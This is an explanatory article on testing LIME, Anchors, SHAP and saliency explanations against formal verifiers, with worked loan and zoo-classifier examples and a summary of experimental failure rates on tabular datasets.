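# Do LIME, Anchors and Saliency Explanations Really Fix a Model's Prediction? Testing Them with Verifiers

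## What does it mean for an explanation to fix a prediction?

Explanation methods take a trained model's prediction and return an account of why the model made it. People want these methods because many models, such as neural networks and ensembles of several hundred decision trees, involve far more arithmetic than a person can follow. LIME, Anchors, gradient saliency and SHAP are among the best known. Each picks out features of the input, such as words in a review, patches of an image or entries on a loan application, and treats them as especially important to the prediction.

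Readers naturally take a list of features as a claim that those features determined the prediction and the others made no difference. We can state this claim exactly in logic, so that it is either true or false of a given model, and programs called verifiers can often check whether it is true.

A classifier is a function f that takes a value for each of a fixed list of features and returns one of a finite number of classes. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) applies this description to decision trees, Bayesian networks (models that compute with probabilities) and neural networks, since only the mapping from inputs to classes matters for explaining a decision. Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes-or-no features: high income, low debt and long employment. It returns "approve" if at least two of the three hold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an applicant with high income, low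 debt and short employment is (1,1,0), so f returns "approve" for her. She is the instance, the input whose prediction needs explaining, and v denotes her three values.

The feature space is every combination of values that f could receive, realistic or not. Here it has eight members, and f approves four of them. Numeric features can be handled the same way when the model only compares them with thresholds. For example, a decision tree that splits age at 18 and at 40 treats all ages between those thresholds alike, so three age bands can replace the infinitely many possible ages.

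### What the four methods compute

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a model near a given instance with a much simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the instance in components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME switches off random subsets of these components, runs the model on each altered copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted samples, with at most K components allowed a non-zero weight. The explanation lists these components and their weights, which are positive if they support the predicted class and negative if they count against it. In the paper's opening example, a model has diagnosed flu, and LIME gives positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative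 weight to the absence of fatigue.

Ribeiro and colleagues require LIME's output to have "local fidelity", meaning that the linear model should behave as f does near the instance. They concede that if f is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Local fidelity does not require the K components to be enough, by themselves, to produce the prediction. Users mostly rely on a looser reading, stated in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), that features with large coefficients are important for the prediction. That study also identifies the sampling step as a source of uncertainty in LIME's output.

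SHAP also produces one number per feature. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, the model's average output when no features are known. They then reveal the instance's features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. Because a feature's effect can depend on which features were revealed before it, SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

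For the loan applicant, an approval scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and all eight applicants count equally. The base value is 1/2. If her high income comes first, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If it comes last, after her low debt and short employment, the output rises from 1/2 to 1. Over all six orders, income and debt average +1/3 each and short employment averages −1/6. These three numbers plus the base value add up to 1, the actual output. Lundberg and Lee prove that averaging over orders gives the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable: the contributions and the base value add up to the output, a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They show that LIME's linear model is also additive, but that its heuristic weighting of samples can violate the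 first or third property. In practice SHAP values are usually estimates too, because calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation.

Gradient saliency needs access to the inside of the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiate an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel of the image. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative, or the largest absolute value across the channels for colour images, and the output is a map the size of the image. The method is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network. Its justification is a first-order approximation, in which the score near the given image behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels with the derivatives as weights.

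Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in photographs. The derivative describes the effect of small changes to the marked pixels, but whether those pixels fix the prediction depends on the effect of arbitrary changes to all the others. The lender example shows that the two can differ greatly. Suppose the lender's model adds the three features and approves at a total of 2 or more. The derivative of that total is 1 for every feature and every applicant, so saliency ranks the applicant's short employment equally with her income and her debt.

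Anchors comes closest to the idea of fixing a prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who also built LIME, designed it so that users could see which inputs an explanation covers. An anchor is an if-then rule made of conditions that the instance meets. For a sentiment model that rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is positive. The method searches for a short rule and estimates its precision by sampling altered inputs that satisfy the rule and counting how often the model gives the same prediction. A rule qualifies if its precision is, with high probability, at least a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

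Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) say that an anchor holds the prediction in place so that changes to the other feature values "do not matter", but their next sentence softens this to a prediction that is "(almost) always the same". *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which presented the forerunner of the method, makes the same qualification in a parenthesis, "with high probability". Readers can easily overlook the parenthesis. One anchor in the 2018 paper, for a model that predicts re-arrest, lists being male and black together with a few facts about the person's record. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from this and similar rules that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. Someone who acts on such a rule will want to know whether the listed facts force the prediction.

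### Sufficient sets

A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction on v if holding those features at v's values forces the same prediction, for every allowed value of the rest. In symbols:

for all x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The domain D is the set of inputs over which the condition must hold. It is the whole feature space unless a narrower domain is stated. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any single feature breaks the condition. The loan applicant has only eight possible feature sets, and the table lists all eight, with every matching applicant counted equally.

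| Features held at (1,1,0) | Matching applicants | Approved | Precision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | insufficient |
| income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | insufficient |
| debt | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | insufficient |
| employment | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | insufficient |
| income, debt | 2 | 2 | 1 | minimal sufficient |
| income, employment | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | insufficient |
| debt, employment | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | insufficient |
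| income, debt, employment | 1 | 1 | 1 | sufficient, redundant |

If an applicant has high income and low debt, two conditions already hold and employment cannot change the prediction. High income alone is insufficient, because an applicant with high income, high debt and short employment, (1,0,0), matches the explanation and is refused. An input that matches the explanation but receives a different prediction is called a counterexample. One counterexample makes an explanation insufficient, even if every other matching input receives the same prediction.

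An explanation that lists all three features is trivially sufficient, because only the applicant herself matches it. It is also redundant, because it stays sufficient without employment. Only sufficient explanations count as redundant, so the pair income and employment is classed as insufficient, even though employment adds nothing to it.

Precision is the share of inputs matching an explanation that get the same prediction, under a stated distribution. In this example it is also the expected output given the features revealed so far, which is the quantity SHAP averaged. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so checking one removal at a time is enough to establish minimality. Adding features can lower precision, however, and here it falls from 3/4 for income alone to 1/2 for income with short employment.

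Precision also depends on who the matching applicants are. Suppose only 2% of the lender's real high-income customers have neither low debt nor long employment. Then {income} has a precision of 0.98 and passes as an anchor at the 0.95 threshold. It is still insufficient over the feature space, because the earlier counterexample still applies.

Narrowing the domain can also change the verdict. If the lender knows that everyone with high income has low debt or long employment, the applicant (1,0,0) cannot exist, and {income} is sufficient over the remaining inputs. Such rules about which feature values can occur together are background knowledge, and it is disputed whether a check that ignores them is fair.

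*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a less artificial example, using a deliberately tiny model trained on a dataset of animals with 17 features each. Boosted trees normally add up scores from many small decision trees, but this model has just one tree for each of seven classes, and each tree tests a single feature. The model predicts the class with the highest score. It classed a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian.

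The seven trees test for a tail, feathers, six legs, fins, a backbone, milk and venom. None of them tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule concerns features that cannot affect the prediction. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the rule's features fixed and samples the rest of the row as a whole from real data. A feature that the model ignores can therefore raise the estimated precision if it is correlated in the data with features that the model uses, which is probably why the rule includes hair and teeth.

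Ignatiev and colleagues reasoned over the whole feature space and found a sufficient set of six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, zero legs and a tail. This set is longer than the anchor and is not the only minimal one. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, Ignatiev's short overview of this line of work, gives the scores at the ends of the seven trees, which show that venom can replace the tail. With venom fixed, the reptile score is 0.029, and the amphibian score can reach only 0.008 without a tail. With the tail fixed instead, the amphibian score stays at −0.055, and the reptile score is higher even without venom, at −0.044. A minimal sufficient set shows that its features are enough, but other sets may be enough too, so someone who receives only the first set might wrongly conclude that venom is irrelevant to the model.

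These sets can also look strange. Darwiche reproduces an example in which a neural network classifies 16 × 16 images of handwritten digits as zeros or ones. For one image of a zero, a minimal sufficient set consists of just three white pixels out of 256. The network labels any image where those three pixels are white as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like.

Nobody can confirm such a statement by trying every image. If each pixel is either black or white, fixing the three pixels leaves 2²⁵³ possible images, about 10⁷⁶. Sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so it can never rule out a counterexample. A verifier is a solver that takes a logical or arithmetic description of the model and a statement about all inputs in a given set, and either proves the statement or returns a counterexample, an input that breaks it. LIME and Anchors only need to run the model, while a verifier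 needs the model's internals written out as constraints.

### Where the definition comes from

Logicians had the underlying idea long before anyone applied it to machine learning. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and a prime implicant is one that loses this guarantee if any condition is removed. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) applied this idea to predictions by looking for the smallest subset of features that, when fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take.

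They compared it with another kind of explanation. For a positive decision, this second kind is a smallest group of positive features that preserves the decision when the remaining positive features turn negative. This requirement is generally weaker, because it tests one setting of the other features instead of all of them. To compute either kind, they compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that gives the same yes or no as the classifier on every input. Explanations are comparatively easy to extract from the diagram, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each type of classifier needs its own compilation method.

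Later in 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* presented a method that does not need the compilation. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background theory is the model, written as constraints. A solver checks whether a given set of feature values, together with the model, entails the prediction. The method works for any model that can be written as constraints for a suitable solver, and the paper demonstrated it on neural networks.

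Ignatiev and colleagues give a small example with an infinite feature space. A model takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it outputs 1, and there are two minimal explanations: the first number is 3, or the second is 2. Either one guarantees the output for infinitely many inputs. They also distinguish a minimal set from a smallest one. If the lender also approved anyone with a guarantor, then for an applicant with a guarantor, high income, low debt and short employment, {guarantor} and {income, debt} would both be minimal, but only {guarantor} would be smallest. Finding a minimal set takes one solver call per feature, while finding a smallest set can take exponentially many.

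More terms have appeared since. "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant), "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" all mean a minimal sufficient set, and Darwiche traces them back to the same concept. In their 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation "optimistic" if it is insufficient and "pessimistic" if it is redundant. They also extended the constraint approach to boosted trees and, they say for the first time, measured the output of LIME and Anchors against explanations that hold over the whole feature space.

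## How does a verifier test a heuristic explanation?

A verifier can only reason about a set of features held fixed, but LIME produces a list of weights and gradient saliency produces a picture. The tester therefore first turns the explanation into a set of features, then writes the model as constraints and asks a solver for an input that matches the original on those features but gets a different class. Choosing the features takes judgement, unlike reading the solver's answer, so whether LIME passes can depend on how the tester cuts its list of weights.

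### Turning the output into a set of features

An Anchors rule needs hardly any conversion. The tester fixes the features in the rule and lets the others vary. The only complication is that a condition on a number may cover a range. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues) gives an example from *adult*, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the example, a person's age is given only as a band from 37 to 48. If the model saw exact ages, a rule that fixed the band would cover more inputs than one that fixed the age, so it would be harder for the prediction to stay the same across all of them. Testers usually avoid the problem by sorting numbers into bands before they train the model.

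LIME, by contrast, gives every feature a weight, so the verifier's result depends on how many features the tester keeps. The loan applicant from before has high income, low debt and short employment. Suppose LIME samples all eight possible applicants and divides a sample's weight by three for every feature that differs from hers. The fitted weights are then +5/8 for her income, +5/8 for her debt and −3/8 for her short employment. The explanation is insufficient if the tester keeps only the top feature, a minimal sufficient set with the top two, and redundant with all three.

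Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) first computed a minimal sufficient set of features for each instance, then ran LIME with the list limited to that size. This helps LIME, because an ordinary user doesn't know how many features would be enough. It also leaves no room for extra features, so one wrong feature can make the list insufficient. LIME's limit counts features of either sign, so a feature marked as counting against the prediction can use up a place.

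The size is somewhat arbitrary because it can depend on the order in which the solver tries to drop features. If a guarantor is also enough for approval and our applicant has one, the solver may find either {guarantor} or {income, debt}. LIME, with the same sampling as before, ranks the guarantor first. Its explanation would count as minimal if the solver found {guarantor}, because LIME would then list one feature, but as redundant if the solver found {income, debt}, because LIME would then have to list two.

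Explanation size also affects any comparison between LIME and Anchors. On a German credit dataset with 21 features per person, the minimal sets averaged 9.0 features, so LIME's lists did too. Anchors determines the length of its own rules, and these averaged 2.2 features. The smallest sufficient sets averaged 6.3. A longer list leaves fewer features free to change the prediction, so LIME had an easier task there than Anchors.

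In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) instead kept every feature whose LIME or SHAP weight supports the predicted class and discarded the rest, so nobody has to choose a number. For the loan applicant, both methods then give {income, debt}, which is the right answer.

In models with dozens of features, though, the sign rule can keep many of them. LIME estimates weights from samples, so a feature that the model ignores can easily get a tiny positive weight and stay in. These extra features make an explanation more likely to pass the test but less likely to be minimal. Yu and colleagues did find that the vast majority of the correct explanations from LIME and SHAP were larger than necessary, but the same was true of Anchors, to which the sign rule does not apply. The rule can also hurt a method by discarding a feature that the prediction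 needs, since a feature may count against the class on average and still be indispensable in combination with the instance's other values.

Saliency maps are the hardest to convert. Their scores have no signs, so the tester has to choose how many of the top pixels to keep. A small number may be too few, however the pixels are ranked. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 784 pixels. The minimal sufficient sets they computed contained 64% of the pixels on average, with averages from 46% to 80% across networks and digit pairs. Keeping only the top 10% of pixels for such a network will probably fail the test, even if the map ranks them sensibly.

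The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest. The solvers did not find a smallest set for any digit within an hour, so much smaller sufficient sets may exist. Darwiche's example of three white pixels shows that they do for some networks. A tester could make the map more likely to pass by keeping two thirds of the image, but few people would accept that much of an image as an explanation.

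### Writing the model as constraints

The encoding has to reproduce the model exactly, because otherwise the solver would prove things about a different model. The zoo classifier from the 2019 paper has only seven trees with one test each, so it is small enough to show in full. The table gives each class's score from its tree, with the winning score for each animal in bold.

| Class | Property tested | Score if present | Score if absent | Pit viper | Toad |
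|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venom | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

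Ignatiev and colleagues give the solver a true-or-false variable for each test, a number r for each tree's contribution and a number v for each class's score. Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes one implication, and every class gets one sum. For the amphibian tree and class, the constraints are:

tail → r₁ = −0.0547

not tail → r₁ = 0.0079

v₁ = r₁

The prediction "reptile" becomes six strict inequalities, v₇ > v₁ through v₇ > v₆, so an input on which another class ties with reptile counts as a failure.

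Larger models need more constraints of the same kinds. The models tested in the 2019 paper had 50 trees per class and up to three tests on each path. Each tree therefore has at most eight paths, which makes at most 400 implications per class. Each class score is a sum of 50 contributions. A feature with several categories, such as occupation, becomes one true-or-false variable per category, with a constraint that exactly one of them is true. For a numeric feature, each threshold in the model gets its own variable, tied to the underlying number so that the solver cannot treat someone as younger than 18 but not younger than 40.

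With two classes, a single sum determines the prediction. Yu and colleagues show a model of three small trees, trained on a few records from *adult*, that predicts an income of $50,000 or more if the trees' contributions sum to more than zero. For a married man with a high-school education who works in sales, the contributions are 0.1063, 0.0707 and −0.0128, which total 0.1642. If his occupation changes to service work, the second contribution falls to −0.2231 and the total turns negative. Any explanation that leaves out his occupation is therefore insufficient. The same goes for his education, marital status and family relationship, and these four features form the only minimal sufficient set.

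Neural networks take more work to encode. The easiest are binarized networks, in which the weights and the signals passed between neurons are almost all +1 or −1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn one into a purely logical formula. A neuron in such a network adds or subtracts each input depending on its weight, shifts and rescales the total, and outputs +1 if the result is zero or more and −1 otherwise. In one example from the paper, a neuron with two inputs outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27, a threshold that accounts for the shifting and rescaling. Since both inputs are +1 or −1, x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. Its arithmetic can therefore be replaced by the statement "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1", which is true exactly when the neuron outputs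 +1.

A neuron with more inputs outputs +1 exactly when at least D of its inputs have the sign that its weights favour, where the threshold D is a whole number. To express this in logic, the encoding adds a variable for each statement "at least j of the first i inputs have the favoured sign" and defines it from the statements about the first i − 1 inputs. The output layer compares the classes in pairs and predicts the class that wins all its comparisons.

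The formulas become large quickly. For networks with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer, the model-counting study by Narodytska and colleagues needed between 21,000 and 75,000 variables, depending on the dataset. A SAT solver can take such a formula directly and search for true-or-false values that satisfy it, or prove that none exist. Much of the formula's size comes from encoding counting constraints as logic. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) presents MiniSatCS, a modified solver that handles these constraints without that encoding.

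Most ordinary networks use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero if it is not. Encoding them for a solver takes real numbers as well as logic. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as y − s, where y is the neuron's output and neither y nor s may be negative. A yes-or-no variable z then forces one of the two to be zero. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For the input (1, 3) the sum is −2, so y is 0 and s is 2. Without z, the solver could also choose y = 1 and s = 3, which satisfies the equation but gives the wrong output. Many classifiers end with a step that converts scores into probabilities, and the encoding can leave it out because it does not change which class ranks first.

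### Asking for a counterexample

Let E stand for the explanation's features held at the instance's values, M for the constraints that describe the model, and π for the inequalities under which the predicted class wins. The tester gives the solver a single formula:

E and M and not π.

One query decides whether the set is sufficient. A solution to the formula is an input that matches the explanation but gets another class, or at least a tie. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. If the formula has no solution, no such input exists and the set is sufficient.

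For the pit viper, E is the Anchors rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". M doesn't use hair or teeth, so the solver's problem is the same as for the rule "no milk, no fins". Those two conditions fix the mammal score at −0.0537 and the fish score at −0.0549, but the other five scores can still vary. The toad has no tail or venom, so its amphibian score is 0.0079, higher than its reptile score of −0.0445.

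A hen is a more obvious counterexample than the toad. It has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and its feathers give it a bird score of 0.2853. It is odd that a method with a target precision of 0.95 returned a rule that covers every hen.

With milk and fins fixed, the other five properties can combine in 32 ways, and the table gives the winner for each. All 16 combinations with feathers are classified as birds. Of the 16 without feathers, the eight with six legs are classified as bugs, and four more that lack a backbone are classified as invertebrates. Of the remaining four, the one with neither tail nor venom is the toad's, and only the other three are classified as reptiles.

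A solver may return any of the 29 counterexamples, including a feathered animal with six legs and no backbone. To learn when an explanation fails, testers can collect more counterexamples by excluding each one they find and running the query again. A verifier can also start from the failed rule and repair it.

If the first query has no solution, one more query per feature shows whether the set is minimal. The tester drops a feature, runs the query on the rest, and restores the feature only if there is a counterexample. The 2019 paper applies this procedure to a bear, which the zoo model classes as a mammal. It starts with all the bear's features and discards those that appear in no tree, which leaves seven. "No feathers" can be dropped, because the bear's milk gives a mammal score of 0.3615 and feathers could raise the bird score only to 0.2853. Milk has to stay, because the model classes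 an animal with feathers and no milk as a bird. The other five features are unnecessary, so {milk} is a minimal sufficient set.

The bear example also shows how a solver can prove something about every input without trying them all. Once milk is fixed, the six other properties can combine in 64 ways, but no rival class can score above 0.2853, so one comparison with 0.3615 covers all 64.

Larger models rarely allow such a short proof, because their trees share features. Suppose one of the bird trees adds 0.2 when there is a tail and another adds 0.3 when there is none. Adding the two maxima gives 0.5, which no animal can reach. The solver has to split the problem into animals with a tail and animals without one, then bound the scores again in each half. Verifiers for neural networks work similarly. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that pushes bounds on the inputs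 through the network layer by layer. If the bounds don't show whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, the solver can split the problem into the two cases. Researchers have used Marabou to compute provably sufficient sets for networks that process images and text.

So far the check has covered the whole feature space. To narrow it, the tester adds a fourth part to the formula, D, which describes the inputs that count. D can be rules about which values occur together, or a neighbourhood of the instance. In one experiment, Narodytska and colleagues allow only inputs that match the Anchors rule and differ from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. The rest of the query stays the same, and a set that passes on the whole feature space also passes on any smaller domain.

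A search for one counterexample cannot distinguish a rule with a single exception from the pit viper rule, which fails on 29 of 32 combinations. Narodytska and colleagues therefore count all the allowed inputs that match the rule and calculate the fraction that also get the predicted class. This fraction is the rule's precision with every allowed input weighted equally. It is 3/32, or about 0.09, for the pit viper rule if the seven tested properties are treated as independent. Anchors estimates precision from samples that resemble its data, so the two figures can differ even when both are accurate.

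Exact counting is infeasible even for small networks, so the study used a program called ApproxMC3. It divides the solutions at random into cells of roughly equal size, counts those in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells. At the default settings, it guarantees only that each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. Narodytska and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the error was closer to 4%.

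## How often do LIME and Anchors fail the test?

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested LIME and Anchors explanations of boosted tree models on every instance of five datasets. Each explanation either passed or failed. Both methods failed most of the time on four of the datasets, but Anchors almost always passed on the fifth. In the same year, Narodytska and colleagues measured how far Anchors' rules fall short on small neural networks.

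### Every instance of five datasets

Three of the datasets come from the Anchors paper. *Adult* holds the census records described earlier. *Lending* holds loans from the Lending Club website, and the task is to predict which turn out bad. *Recidivism* covers people who left North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980, and the task is to predict who reoffends. Ignatiev and colleagues added *compas*, a dataset about defendants that is well known because of racial bias in the software that scored them, and *german*, which labels people as good or bad credit risks.

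Each dataset had its own model, trained on a random 80% of the rows with XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. Using more than 50 trees per class or a depth greater than three did not improve accuracy much, so the models were not too simple for these datasets. LIME and Anchors then explained every distinct row, 15,467 in all, and a solver checked each explanation over the whole feature space. The average check took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds, depending on the dataset.

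Ignatiev published SHAP's results from the same experiment in his 2020 overview. The table combines the two.

| Dataset (distinct rows) | Method | Insufficient | Redundant | Minimal sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | Anchors | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| | LIME | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| | SHAP | 70.7% | 10.2% | 19.1% |
| lending (4,414) | Anchors | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| | LIME | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
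| | SHAP | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| recidivism (3,696) | Anchors | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | LIME | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| | SHAP | 85.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| compas (778) | Anchors | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| | LIME | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| | SHAP | 60.4% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| german (1,000) | Anchors | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| | LIME | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| | SHAP | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

Across all rows, 64% of Anchors' rules and 61% of LIME's lists were insufficient. Without the lending dataset, the shares rise to 89% and 75%. Ignatiev and colleagues were surprised that neither method clearly beat the other, because Anchors was meant to improve on LIME. However, LIME's lists took their length from the solver's minimal sets, which gave LIME an advantage. The overview gives no rule for reducing SHAP's weights to a set, so SHAP's figures are harder to interpret.

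Anchors had no such help, and many of its failures came from rules that were too short. Every sufficient set had at least three features on german and at least four on recidivism, while Anchors' rules averaged 2.2 and 3.3. A rule shorter than every sufficient set fails no matter which features it contains. So the failures on these two datasets mostly show that Anchors stopped adding features too early, and give little evidence about whether it picked sensible ones.

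LIME's failures are more damaging than Anchors' because a sufficient set of the same length always existed, so whenever LIME's list was insufficient, LIME had chosen the wrong features. This happened for 94.1% of the rows in the recidivism dataset. That figure doesn't show how close each list came to being sufficient, because a list with five of the six features it needs fails just as a list with none of them does.

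Some of LIME's lists were redundant because the solver's minimal set was not always the smallest possible, as in the guarantor example. On compas, 20.6% of LIME's explanations were redundant, its highest rate on any dataset. Among LIME's sufficient lists, nearly three quarters on compas and 146 of 147 on german included at least one unnecessary feature.

Counting these cases against LIME is a little harsh, because each redundant list contains a smaller sufficient set than the one the solver found. The redundancy rates also fit this explanation. Only 0.4% of LIME's lists were redundant on lending, where the solver's minimal sets were on average no longer than the smallest sets. LIME's redundancy was highest on compas and german, where the minimal sets were noticeably longer than the smallest ones.

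Anchors' explanations were redundant at most 1.7% of the time, as one would expect from a method that starts with an empty rule and adds conditions only until the rule looks good enough.

### Why lending is different

Lending has only nine features, the fewest of the five datasets, and its minimal sufficient sets averaged 1.4 features. Since each set has at least one feature, a single feature must have fixed the prediction for at least 60% of the rows. No combination of the other features, however rare, can change the prediction in those rows, so that feature has a precision of exactly 1 whatever distribution the samples come from. Anchors can find it in the first round of its search.

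The feature is probably the FICO score, a credit score widely used in the United States. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2018 that very high or very low scores were enough by themselves to settle their own lending model's prediction. One of their anchors predicts a bad loan whenever the score is 649 or lower. For scores in the middle range, the model also took the size of the loan into account. The link to the 2019 results is a conjecture, because Ignatiev and colleagues do not say which features appeared in their lending rules, and the 2018 model had 400 trees and used a balanced version of the data.

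LIME failed on lending eight times as often as Anchors did. When the explanation can include only one feature, LIME passes only if it ranks the decisive feature first. It ranks features by their average effect over many altered copies of the instance, and a feature with a large average effect may not be the one that fixes this prediction.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), by Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, uses a hypothetical model to show that the top-ranked words can fail to fix a prediction even without sampling error. The model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls the film both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average each word's contribution over all orders of adding the words. For this review, the exact values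 are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The top two words are therefore "good" and "nice", but a review with only those two words scores 0.7. "Very" and "good" together fix the score at 0.9, although "very" ranks last.

### How Anchors decides that a rule is good enough

Anchors can fail the test often and still meet its own guarantee, because that guarantee is weaker than sufficiency. The way Anchors searches for a rule shows what it guarantees.

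The Anchors search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. For the loan applicant with high income, low debt and short employment, the first candidates are {income}, {debt} and {employment}. If all matching applicants count equally, their precisions are 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4. Anchors estimates these precisions by running the model on altered inputs. Each run takes time, so the search is designed to avoid wasting runs on clearly bad candidates.

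Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Anchors treats each candidate rule as a machine. For each pull, it draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it. The pull counts as a win if the prediction stays the same.

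The KL-LUCB algorithm chooses which candidates to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence limit for the precision of each candidate. At every step it takes one sample for the candidate with the highest average so far and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops once the second candidate's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower limit. In the loan example, {employment} soon drops out, and most samples go to {income} and {debt}.

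Anchors uses beam search, which means it keeps the ten best candidates in each round and extends all of them in the next, because keeping only one would make an early mistake permanent. If a candidate might meet the threshold of 0.95, Anchors keeps sampling until the candidate's lower limit is above 0.95 or its upper limit is below it. Among the rules that pass, Anchors returns the one with the largest coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. The search always ends, because a rule that lists all of the instance's features always passes.

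The resulting guarantee is

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where A is the rule, τ is the threshold of 0.95 and δ is 0.05. In words, the rule's true precision is at least 0.95 with a probability of at least 95%. The remaining 5% covers bad luck in the sampling. Precision here means precision under Anchors' own sampling distribution, which for tabular data comes from real rows.

Even when Anchors meets its guarantee, up to one in twenty matching inputs can get a different prediction. Anchors is likely to return a rule with such exceptions because it favors rules that cover more inputs. Among the lender's real customers, {income} has a precision of 0.98 and {income, debt} has a precision of 1. Both meet the 0.95 threshold, but {income} applies to more customers, so Anchors returns it, as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to do.

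The search can also miss rare counterexamples because it draws a limited number of samples. If 59 samples in a row keep the prediction, a simple statistical test can reject a precision below 0.95 at the 5% level, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. KL-LUCB needs more samples because it uses wider limits to allow for repeated comparisons, but 59 gives a rough idea of the scale. If one matching input in a thousand is a counterexample, 59 samples have only about a 6% chance of including one.

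Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two anchors with different predictions could apply to the same input, but they consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest raising the threshold if one occurs. Sufficient sets can't conflict, because an input that matched both would need two predictions at once. So if two anchors have different predictions and some possible input satisfies both rules, at least one of the anchors is insufficient, and no verifier is needed to show it.

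### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska and colleagues checked whether the precision figures that Anchors reports are right. They trained small binarized networks on the adult, lending and recidivism datasets. The networks were 82%, 83% and 63% accurate, about the same as boosted trees on the same data. Because accuracy on recidivism was low, some of the recidivism anchors explain the predictions of a rather poor model.

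They then picked 300 inputs at random from each test set and let Anchors explain them with the usual threshold of 0.95. On average, Anchors reported a precision of more than 0.99. For each rule they compared this figure with a ratio of two counts:

precision = (allowed inputs that match the rule and get the predicted class) ÷ (allowed inputs that match the rule).

ApproxMC3 estimates both counts. The study runs the whole calculation twice, once over every combination of feature values and once over only the inputs near the instance.

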